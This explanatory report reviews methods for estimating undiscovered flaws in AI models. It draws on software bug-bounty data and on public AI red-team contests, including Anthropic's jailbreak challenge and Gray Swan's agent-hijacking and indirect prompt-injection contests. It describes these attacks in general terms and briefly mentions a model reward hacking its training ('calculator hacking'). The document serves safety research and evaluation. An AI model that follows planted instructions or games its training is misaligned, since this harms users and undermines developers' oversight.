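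Their method works like a gambler's bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit, for example 10%. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 5% after each test session without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 45% after each session with one. If the true chance is exactly 10%, he breaks even on average, and if it's higher, he loses. So he has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying his money by 20 while the true chance is still 10% or more. Once he does, the developer can stop testing. Since early sessions usually turn up many new failures, which would wipe out most of a single gambler's money, the full method spreads the money over many gamblers who start at different times.

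Li and colleagues tried this on records of 5,001 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 categories. At first, a new session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. The researchers needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%.

To certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in a session is below one in a million, even the boldest gambler would need about three million sessions in a row without one, by the 3/p rule. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound ignores how much damage each failure does. If an event is too rare for sampling to detect and its harm has no upper limit, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm.

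### Comparing two teams' lists

Another way to estimate the total number of flaws is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many in the next catch have marks. Suppose insiders find 60 flaws, outsiders find 50, and 20 are on both lists. The outsiders found 20 of the insiders' 60, or a third. If they also found a third of all flaws, the total is 150. The two teams have found 90 different flaws, so about 60 are still unfound.

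The calculation works only if the flaws one team finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other team. But some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the model has 25 easy flaws and 300 hard ones. Each team finds 20 of the easy ones, with 16 in common. The insiders also find 40 hard ones and the outsiders 30, with four in common. The lists still contain 60 and 50 flaws, with 20 on both, so the estimate is still 150. The true total is 325, and 235 flaws remain undiscovered.

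Easy flaws make the overlap too large (a positive covariance, in Littlewood and colleagues' terms), so the estimated total is too small. The estimate can also be too large. If insiders look mainly for weapon instructions and outsiders mainly for bad medical advice, they might have only two flaws in common, and the estimate would rise to 1,500. Comparing the lists cannot reveal flaws that neither team could ever find.

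In ordinary software, searchers seem to find few of the same vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software vulnerabilities, mentions an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held "zero-day" vulnerabilities (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) each year. The rate could be this low because there are a great many vulnerabilities or because searchers look in different places. The review calls it an open question whether finding vulnerabilities eventually uses them up. Researchers found no clear sign of this in mature software, but they did find a decline in vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

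### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some recent research tries to predict how often a language model will fail in known ways, including failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with public weights on 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

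Repeating every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used a method that needs fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make it comply more readily, collected its answers, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they count that answer as one two-hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This method requires access to the model's internals, which only the lab's own staff have for most leading models.

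Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A lab with a reliable estimate for one wording of a request therefore can't infer much about the probability when a stranger words it differently.

Jones and colleagues deal with this by studying many requests at once. They take the ten queries in a test set that are most likely to elicit the bad behaviour and convert each probability into a score. When they plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such high scores are, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to forecast rarer failures. With 1,000 queries, they can use the difference between the riskiest 1% and the riskiest 0.1% to forecast the riskiest 0.001%, which the test set is too small to contain.

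Since the line depends on only ten points, one odd test set can tilt it. In the main tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts underestimated the risk of the single riskiest query 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, but a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores made them 72% of the time. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. To get from 1,000 test queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion a day, a lab would have to extend the line 2.5 million-fold and assume that it stays straight.

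A different approach is to replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The method takes conversations people had with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write its own. An automated grader counts cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. These counts serve as a forecast, which the researchers compare with what happens after release.

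For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, where the two could be compared. But when the researchers forecast actual rates for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that had appeared in an earlier model. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and there were 35.2. Most of the larger errors seem to have come from imperfect copies of the tools and settings that the model has in real use, which engineers may be able to improve.

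This method also has a lower limit, which Williams and colleagues set at about 0.003% of conversations for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. At a billion conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 30,000 times a day. Outsiders can also use the method with public collections of chats instead of private records, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

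*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst results on a few tasks accurately predict their worst results on many. Such an agent could still be dangerous, but its developers would have a better idea of the danger before releasing it.

Attackers make all these calculations unreliable. A rare flaw stops being rare once someone posts it online, and Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may also adapt their queries to the model. The Good–Turing estimate fails in the same way, because the next report may come from someone who has just learned a new technique.

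The model also changes, and each new version may lack some of the old flaws and have others that nobody has reported, so lists of flaws from different versions don't describe the same population. The four releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out between August 2025 and March 2026, so a team had about two months to estimate the flaws in one before the next arrived.

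## What has software security shown about small teams, crowds and bug bounties?

Outsiders have been looking for faults in commercial software for decades, and several companies keep records of who found what and when. Researchers have used these records to work out how much a crowd adds to the work of a company's own team.

### Enough eyeballs

The programmer Eric Raymond summarized the argument for crowds as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the operating system Linux. In its early days, Torvalds sometimes released a new version more than once a day so that volunteers could try it and send corrections. Raymond put the law more carefully in *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on why this worked. He wrote that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, they will soon describe almost every problem clearly,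 and someone will find the fix obvious.

Raymond called a bug "shallow" if it was easy for at least one of the people looking at it. He accepted that extra testers may leave the deepest bug as complicated as before, but they raise the chance that somebody has the right skills for it. He also thought that debugging divides well among many people, because testers need to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to one another. Volunteers also select themselves. Someone who has used a program, learned how it works and sent in a plausible repair probably has something to contribute.

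Raymond first wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds replied that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. A rare flaw may therefore go unnoticed even in a crowd with many people who could fix it.

Raymond's main evidence for Linus's Law was that Linux ran reliably. He argued that if the law were false, a system so complex, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed. This is rather weak evidence about security. Users complain when a program crashes, but a vulnerability causes no trouble until somebody exploits it, so a system can run reliably for years with many vulnerabilities. Linus's Law could therefore hold for the bugs users notice but not for the ones most useful to an attacker.

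Raymond (2002) cautioned in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that users who don't know a program's source code, the text programmers write and edit, tend to report only surface symptoms. He found such reports not very useful. Linux volunteers could read the code, but most chatbot users can see only the chatbot's answers.

### Thirty-five bounty programmes

Bug bounties allow a better test of Linus's Law, because the company pays only for bugs it accepts and can record the date and recipient of each payment. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses records from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, from the platform's launch in December 2013 to February 2016.

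They found that the number of bugs discovered in a programme, B, grew slightly faster than the number of researchers enrolled in it, h:

B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries, and one with ten times as many had about 12.6 times as many. If researchers had mostly been finding the same bugs, discoveries would have risen much more slowly than the number of researchers.

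Individual researchers soon slowed down. The chance that one person finds a k-th bug in a given programme fell as k^−1.85, so a second bug was about 28% as likely as a first, and a tenth about 1.4% as likely. Rewards rose as a researcher found more bugs, but too slowly to make up for the falling chance of finding them. The expected payoff, calculated as a researcher's total reward after k bugs multiplied by the chance of getting that far, fell as k^−0.45.

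Researchers who moved between bug bounty programmes did better. Across all programmes, a researcher was about 9% as likely to find a tenth bug as a first, and the expected payoff rose slightly with each successive bug.

Discoveries also slowed as a programme aged. The weekly number of bugs found fell as t^−0.4, where t is the number of weeks since launch, so by week 32 it was a quarter of what it had been in the first week. If this pattern continued, the total would never level off, and a programme's second year would produce a little over half as many bugs as its first. Some programmes did not follow the pattern. Twitter's produced bugs at an almost constant rate, and that of the Russian social network VKontakte was busiest months after it opened.

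Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers are more valuable together and can't simply replace one another. If they could, a company could hire the best few and close its bounty programme. Uber designed its 2016 programme partly to select security staff, and Maillart and colleagues warn that this could discourage anyone who doesn't expect a job offer. They advise companies to prioritise recruiting people who have never looked at the software over keeping those who have already done well.

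This agrees with the theory of Brady and colleagues, in which each tester is a new environment for a program. But the exponent of 1.10 supports the theory less strongly than it seems to, because a large, popular website attracts more researchers and probably has more bugs too. The two numbers would rise together even if researchers added nothing to one another's work. Maillart and colleagues compared different programmes and did not test the effect of doubling the number of researchers in one programme. The coverage formulas suggest that doubling the number would bring diminishing returns, because any one piece of software has a limited number of easily found bugs.

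The data also cover only rewards, so someone who searched for a month and found nothing presumably doesn't appear in them. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs is bound to rise with the number of people, and an exponent close to 1 is not very surprising.

Maillart and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no measure of effort. A researcher who stops after two bugs may have run out of ideas, or may have left for a newer programme with easier money. The study found signs that researchers were leaving for newer programmes. In its simplest calculation, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. The steep fall in each person's discoveries therefore reflects a loss of interest as well as a limit on skill. Either way, a company that relies on the same hunters year after year will get less and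 less from them.

### What Google got for higher rewards

Google's bounty programme comes closer to an experiment. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for vulnerabilities in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least important ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Most of the research team worked at Google and had access to its private records.

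After Google raised its bug bounty payments, the number of vulnerabilities found rose from about 37 a month to about 50. The study estimated from this that doubling the average payment would bring in roughly 20% more vulnerabilities, which is a poor return if all vulnerabilities count equally. But hunters had found only six vulnerabilities in the most important systems in the 18 months before the change, and they found 20 in the six months after. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

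About as many new people sent in a report each month as before, and the vast majority of them never found a genuine bug. Wang and colleagues trace the newcomers' larger share to a small group of highly productive people. Hunters who had taken part before the change found fewer vulnerabilities overall but more of the valuable ones, apparently because they focused on those.

Skill seems to have mattered more than numbers in these results. But the skilled people did not work for Google, and Google presumably couldn't have identified them in advance, so it had to keep the offer open to everyone to reach them.

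Twenty-six vulnerabilities in the most important systems is a small sample. Google also opened a separate programme for its cloud services in October 2024, with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted some bug hunters. But Wang and colleagues left out everything that came from special grants and events for top researchers, which probably made the increase look smaller. Two other Google programmes that hadn't raised their rewards changed little over the same period.

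Wang and colleagues also suggest why the total rose so much less than the number of important vulnerabilities. Hunters may already have been finding nearly all the easy vulnerabilities they could. When the pay is higher, some of them then spend weeks on a hard target they would otherwise have skipped.

### Bounties compared with salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox, with the cost of employing security researchers. Over three years, Chrome's programme paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, an average of nearly $1,160 each. Firefox's paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties, an average of $3,000 each.

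The Chrome and Firefox bug bounties each cost a little over $500 a day, about the estimated cost of one developer on a browser security team. Through these programmes, outsiders found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Few developers could have found that many alone. SecurityWeek reported the bounties' advantage as anywhere from twofold to several hundredfold.

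Bounties saved money partly because hunters, unlike employees, weren't paid for months in which they found nothing. Most people who received any reward received only one, and Finifter and colleagues found that hunting for these programmes didn't usually pay as well as a full-time job. The company also has to pay staff to read each report, reproduce the problem and write the repair. On the other hand, hunters were searching browsers that the companies' own teams had already checked, so the vulnerabilities they found were probably harder to find than average.

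The companies still depended on people other than bounty hunters for about three quarters of the vulnerabilities they patched. According to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), Finifter and colleagues found that most reports came from inside the two firms. By 2012, though, outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical vulnerabilities than Google was.

Even a cheap bug bounty would be poor value if outsiders only found what staff would have found a month later. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, using 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the public code behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders had submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

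Staff and outsiders found different kinds of bugs. In Chromium, the most common type in internal reports was reading or writing past the end of a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported that the program kept using memory it had already given up. In Firefox, outsiders concentrated on the code that represents the contents of a web page, while staff found more bugs in the part that speeds up JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. In both browsers, the two groups' bugs also differed in severity and in the versions affected, by more than chance would explain.

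Some of this has little to do with talent. About 79% of outside reports on Chromium concerned the released version, compared with 50% of internal ones, because staff spend more time on versions still in development. Google also has an automated system, ClusterFuzz, that looks for crashes by feeding the browser junk data and can file its own bug reports. A company could copy some of the outsiders' habits by telling a few employees to behave like customers, but it would first need to know which habits it lacked.

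Atefi and colleagues also compared the bounty hunters with real attackers. They could identify only 55 exploited vulnerabilities across the two browsers, so the comparison is rough. In Firefox, outside hunters seldom reported bugs in the component that attackers exploited most often. Because bounty hunters look for bugs that earn rewards, they may not search the components that attackers target.

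### When two people find the same vulnerability

An extra tester's value depends on how often she finds something that nobody else would have. Herr and colleagues counted how many serious vulnerabilities in four pieces of software were reported independently by at least two parties. One was OpenSSL, a free code library that websites use to encrypt traffic.

| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | With a second finder | Share |
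|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version of their paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers, partly because it counted some Chrome duplicates that ClusterFuzz itself had filed. For the revised version, they checked Chrome's duplicates by hand.

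The much lower figure in the previous section, 5.7% a year, comes from the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). The researchers obtained data on more than 200 working attacks that a private group had built over 14 years, each using a vulnerability that the software's maker didn't know about. Outsiders typically found and published fewer than 1% of these vulnerabilities within 90 days. The vulnerabilities stayed usable for 6.9 years on average, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half.

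Herr and colleagues think Ablon and Bogart's 90-day figure is too low to apply generally. In their records, a second party found 9.5% of Chrome's serious vulnerabilities and 20.2% of Android's within three months. But the two teams measured different things. Herr's team counted any two parties who reported the same problem to the software's maker, while Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found vulnerabilities that a specialist group had kept secret. That group had presumably looked in places where few other people did.

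In both sets of records, most vulnerabilities had only one known finder. This may be because there are so many vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart add that each may also be so hard to find that years pass before someone else finds it.

Under the capture–recapture method, so little overlap implies that a great many vulnerabilities are still unknown. However, real records understate the overlap, because nobody else can find a vulnerability once it has been repaired. Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to repair one in the public version, which limited the time for a second person to find it. When Ablon and Bogart counted over the whole 14 years, the overlap rose to 40%. For two lists of fixed length, quadrupling the overlap cuts the estimated total to a quarter. Overlap rates therefore give only a very uncertain estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain, even in software that experts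 have studied for years.

Whether testing is worthwhile depends partly on how many vulnerabilities a system has. Eric Rescorla raised this question in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, citing Brady and colleagues on how quickly testing a large system reaches diminishing returns. If vulnerabilities are so plentiful that an attacker can always find another, repairing one does little good. It may even do harm, because a published repair shows attackers where the problem was and many users are slow to install it.

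The decline in vulnerability discoveries in the operating system OpenBSD is evidence against this pessimism. Andy Ozment measured the decline for his dissertation and also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same vulnerabilities. Atefi and colleagues found that vulnerabilities were easier to discover in browser versions still under development than in finished versions, which suggests that testers remove many of the easy ones before release.

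They also found that second discoveries cluster in the first few days after the original report, then continue at a low rate for a very long time. They take this to mean that there is a limited pool of easy vulnerabilities, which several people find at almost the same moment, and that others may stay hidden for years. The data show the same long tail in two of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world.

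### Old flaws in public code

In 2014, two teams discovered a vulnerability in OpenSSL that became known as Heartbleed. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. As much as two thirds of web traffic depended on OpenSSL. Any programmer could have read the faulty code, which had been public for about two years.

Heartbleed is a common objection to Linus's Law. Raymond's defenders can answer that the law requires enough people to read the code, and too few read OpenSSL's. Herr and colleagues note that the project had very little money until a few years before they wrote. But defenders can give the same answer whenever a bug survives for a long time, which makes the law hard to disprove.

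Neel Mehta of Google and a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, found Heartbleed independently within days of each other. If each team had the same small chance of finding it every day and needed two years on average, the chance that both would find it within five days of each other would be less than 1%. Something probably led both teams to the same part of the code at the same time, such as a new technique or recent news about similar bugs. If so, that trigger mattered more than the number of people who could have looked.

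More contributors can also mean more mistakes. In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied the core of a version of Linux and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Some of this must be because large, complicated files need more developers. The study also counted people who changed the code, whereas Raymond's argument relies on people who only test it as well. But in a project like Linux, the people who test the code often change it too, and each correction can introduce another error.

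In 2026, AI models began to find vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for far longer than Heartbleed. That April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and another that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, for 16 years. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code, and Ozment had seen discoveries of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD become rarer. That decline showed only that the existing methods were finding fewer vulnerabilities.

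Supporters of wide scrutiny can point out that the breakthrough came from a new kind of tester, as Brady and colleagues would have predicted, while supporters of small teams can reply that one company's model found what the public had missed despite decades of access. It may also be that nobody exploited these vulnerabilities during those decades, in which case missing them did users no harm until a machine could find them cheaply.

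### What carries over to language models

Bounties work well in software partly because a bug hunter can prove her claim. She sends a file that makes the browser crash or leak data, and an engineer opens it and sees the same thing. But Herr and colleagues came across reports that Chrome's engineers couldn't reproduce, and most reports to Google's programme lead to no bug. Proof is often much less clear with a language model, because its answers vary from run to run and there is no full specification to check them against.

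Programmers can also remove the cause of a software vulnerability. Once Firefox's developers correct the faulty code, every updated copy is free of that vulnerability, and Firefox has one fewer unless the fix adds another. Retraining a model is less certain to remove a failure and can have side effects. The evidence that years of searching made OpenBSD safer is therefore only weak evidence that the same effort would make a model safer.

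A lab would not have years to collect reports on a model, because a new one comes out about every two months. If reports declined as they did on HackerOne, the first nine weeks would bring only about a third of a full year's reports, and users would move to the next model before most of the rest arrived. However, a new release attracts attention, much as a new bounty programme does, and testers get another chance to find a flaw that persists from one model to the next.

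Outsiders also have less access to most leading AI models than to browsers. Outside bug hunters can read the code of Chromium and Firefox just as the staff can, which must account for some of their success. Outsiders testing most leading AI models are more like the users Raymond described, who see only the symptoms, so the results from browsers may overstate what outsiders could find in a closed model. But a nurse or a Yoruba speaker can notice a chatbot's bad answer without the years of programming training needed to find a browser vulnerability, so the pool of possible testers is far larger than the few hundred people Google pays each year.

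The differences between insiders and outsiders probably carry over to AI best, because they come from people's habits and knowledge rather than anything specific to browsers. Google's experience with rewards should be useful too, at least for flaws that take weeks of skilled work to find. A lab that wants outsiders to look for ways to get weapon instructions from its system can offer large rewards for those without raising its rewards for minor faults.

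Nearly all of this evidence concerns security vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues removed every other kind of bug from their data, and Atefi and colleagues collected only security reports. Neither study can show how well a crowd would find a failure such as an AI system giving the wrong dose of fever medicine. Attackers have no use for such an error, and few bounty programmes would pay people to report it.

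## What have public red-team contests on AI models shown about coverage?

Contests on AI models fill some gaps in the software evidence because their organisers count failed attempts as well as successful ones. In two cases, Anthropic also estimated the hours people spent, which the HackerOne records don't include.

### Anthropic's week-long challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new safeguard on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that read what a user types and what the model writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a question it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a whole set of such questions. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons.

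Entrants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. On the third day, Anthropic began offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so everyone attacked the same system.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the system in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth and seventh days, when four teams did. One team had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four teams a total of $55,000.

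Anthropic's contest drew 3,700 hours of work in a week, about what one full-time employee does in two years, for about $15 an hour in prize money. The average entrant spent 11 hours and held nearly 900 chats. About 1.2% of entrants passed every level, and 0.3% found a universal jailbreak. Both percentages may be too high because the total of 339 entrants may leave out anyone who tried the first level and failed. Anthropic's chart shows the same number of people passing that level.

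One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours gives an estimated detection rate of about 0.00027 per hour, but an estimate based on a single success is very uncertain. If the rate was constant, the 95% confidence interval runs from one success per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

The chance of success per hour probably wasn't constant. If each winning team had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing on the last two would have been less than 1%. The late prizes explain some of this, as does the time it takes to get through eight levels. Entrants also presumably learned from what had failed. Forty hours from one person may therefore be worth a good deal more than an hour from each of 40 people, but the formula for n testers treats the two as equal.

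The challenge was also extremely narrow, so Anthropic learned a lot about one safeguard on one subject but nothing about other subjects, such as doses of fever medicine. Entrants spent an average of about 460 hours on each question. In the invented lab with 20 testers and six weeks, each combination of subject and language got less than two and a half hours.

### The invited bounty before it

Anthropic had already tried a prototype of the classifiers on a smaller, invited group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the public challenge, reports that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. The group included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers.

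About 183 participants were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and set off the classifiers at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% margin of error from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The estimate could be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. They submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. No report got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as the unprotected model, no participant had got answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports.

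The invited group put in more hours than the public but found no universal jailbreak, while the public found one. This doesn't show that the public was better at finding them, because chance could explain the difference. If the one universal jailbreak had been equally likely to turn up in any of the 8,420 hours across both programmes, it would have had nearly an even chance of turning up in the public week. The two groups also tested different systems. The invited group's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, which made it impractical to release, and Anthropic made its classifiers much more permissive before the public week.

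The clean result from the invited bounty also rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours of work. At that rate, 100 attackers each working a 40-hour week would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic points out that real attackers would face other difficulties. They would have no grader to tell them whether the instructions were right, and the company could watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weakness they were using.

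One report in the invited bounty seemed at first to have gotten answers to every question. The engineers traced this to a mistake they had made in installing the classifiers, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Nobody had asked participants to look for installation errors, so the bounty extended coverage to them by accident.

Some of the other high scores were weaker evidence that the classifiers could be bypassed. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading instead. People paid by the point will look for the easiest way to score, even if it means fooling the grader, which would not help someone trying to build a weapon.

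Anthropic has continued to combine different groups of testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a later version of the classifiers, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank red-teamers recruited through HackerOne, the British and American government institutes, and the research organisation FAR.AI.

### Bigger crowds and longer lists of targets

The best-known early contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. More than 2,200 people, working in 50-minute sessions, held over 17,000 conversations with eight models from different companies. About 15% of those conversations produced a failure that the judges accepted. The contest showed that some failures were easy to find in 2023, but 50-minute sessions could reveal much less about rare ones, since the winners of Anthropic's challenge needed most of a week.

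The security company Gray Swan has run several of the largest contests since then. Its first took place in September and October 2024 and offered $40,000 in prizes. By Gray Swan's count, 631 participants made 100,000 attempts on 25 models.

In March and April 2025 it ran a much larger contest on AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or looking up medical records. The organisers listed 44 things the agents must not do, such as showing one patient another patient's records, and entrants tried to make 22 models do them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model did every forbidden thing at least once.

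Gray Swan's next big agent contest took place in the last quarter of 2025. Entrants had to plant instructions in material that an agent would read during its work. To win, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful without its user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models.

| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Prize money |
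|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | 1 | over 300,000 | 4 | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan's planted-instruction contest, late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

In both Gray Swan contests, about one attempt in 30 succeeded, and each success cost less than $5 in prize money, compared with an average of nearly $1,160 for Chrome's bounties. In Anthropic's challenge, success meant passing all eight levels, and there were at least 75,000 chats per success.

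The successes were cheap partly because so many of them hit the same targets. The agent contest had 22 models and 44 forbidden actions, or 968 possible targets. Entrants succeeded 62,000 times, an average of 64 per target. If a browser company received 64 reports of the same bug, it would pay for the first and close the rest as duplicates. The comparison isn't exact, since two entrants may have broken the same target in different ways.

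The strongest entrants seem to have run out of targets. The top five each finished with 924 different successes, so the organisers ranked them by speed (Gray Swan, 2025). Since 924 is 21 times 44, each of the five had probably made every model that counted for the ranking do everything on the organisers' list. A sixth person with the same skills could have added little or nothing to the coverage of that list, although the agents no doubt had many other flaws.

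The later contest showed a clearer difference between models. Entrants broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 targets that counted towards the results, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on only 13. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 0.5% against Opus. Each model had a similar number of attackers, mostly between 130 and 160, so Dziemian and colleagues think the gap reflects differences between the models rather than in the attention they received.

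That kind of comparison may be the most useful thing a contest produces. A company choosing an agent to handle its email can learn that one model is many times harder to hijack than another. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, makes this case in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It also lists efficient coverage of "the enormous space of possible natural language attacks" among the unsolved problems.

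The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. For the 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan divided successes by chats and got rates between about 1.5% and 6.5%, while Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions and got an average of 12.7%. In the planted-instruction contest, entrants could read the agent's whole conversation before attacking it, which few real attackers can do, and the organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-attempt attacks.

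### Who finds the failures

In the planted-instruction contest, the top 50 entrants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes. The other 414 averaged two or three successes each.

If the 50 busiest entrants and the 50 most successful were largely the same people, then they were no better per attempt than everyone else and made about 60 times as many attempts each. That would suggest that the best red-teamers differ from the rest mainly in persistence. But they may also have chosen harder models and targets, in which case these averages would understate their skill.

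Success was a little less concentrated in the agent contest, perhaps because its leaders ran out of targets. The top ten had at least 14% of all successes, and 161 people won money.

A lab could try to hire the best 50 and do without the other 414, but it would first have to identify the best, as with Google's bounty hunters. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Few labs would have thought of recruiting him for a security team. Gray Swan now uses its contests partly as auditions, and it offered the ten best entrants in the 2025 agent contest fast-tracked job interviews with itself and the AI Security Institute.

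Finding such people may be getting harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking an agent takes much more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did. About 15,000 people belong to the company's online community, and Fredrikson said that number would certainly be falling if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep them interested. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

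Organisers have responded with more frequent contests and more money. The planted-instruction contest returned five times between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, seven and a half times the prize money of the late-2025 contest. If entrants respond as Google's bounty hunters did, most of the extra effort will go to hard targets.

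### Do the findings carry over to other models?

The two large Gray Swan contests provide evidence on Longpre and Appel's point that different companies' systems often share flaws. Attackers can also reuse what they learn when systems share flaws.

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the agent contest and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt at each forbidden action, the attacks made models do between 20% and 60% of them, depending on the model. With ten attempts at each, most models did nearly all of them. Two of the 19 models hadn't been in the contest, so entrants had in effect found flaws in models they had not attacked. Models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses.

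Dziemian and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,679 attacks and found that whether an attack worked on a second model depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

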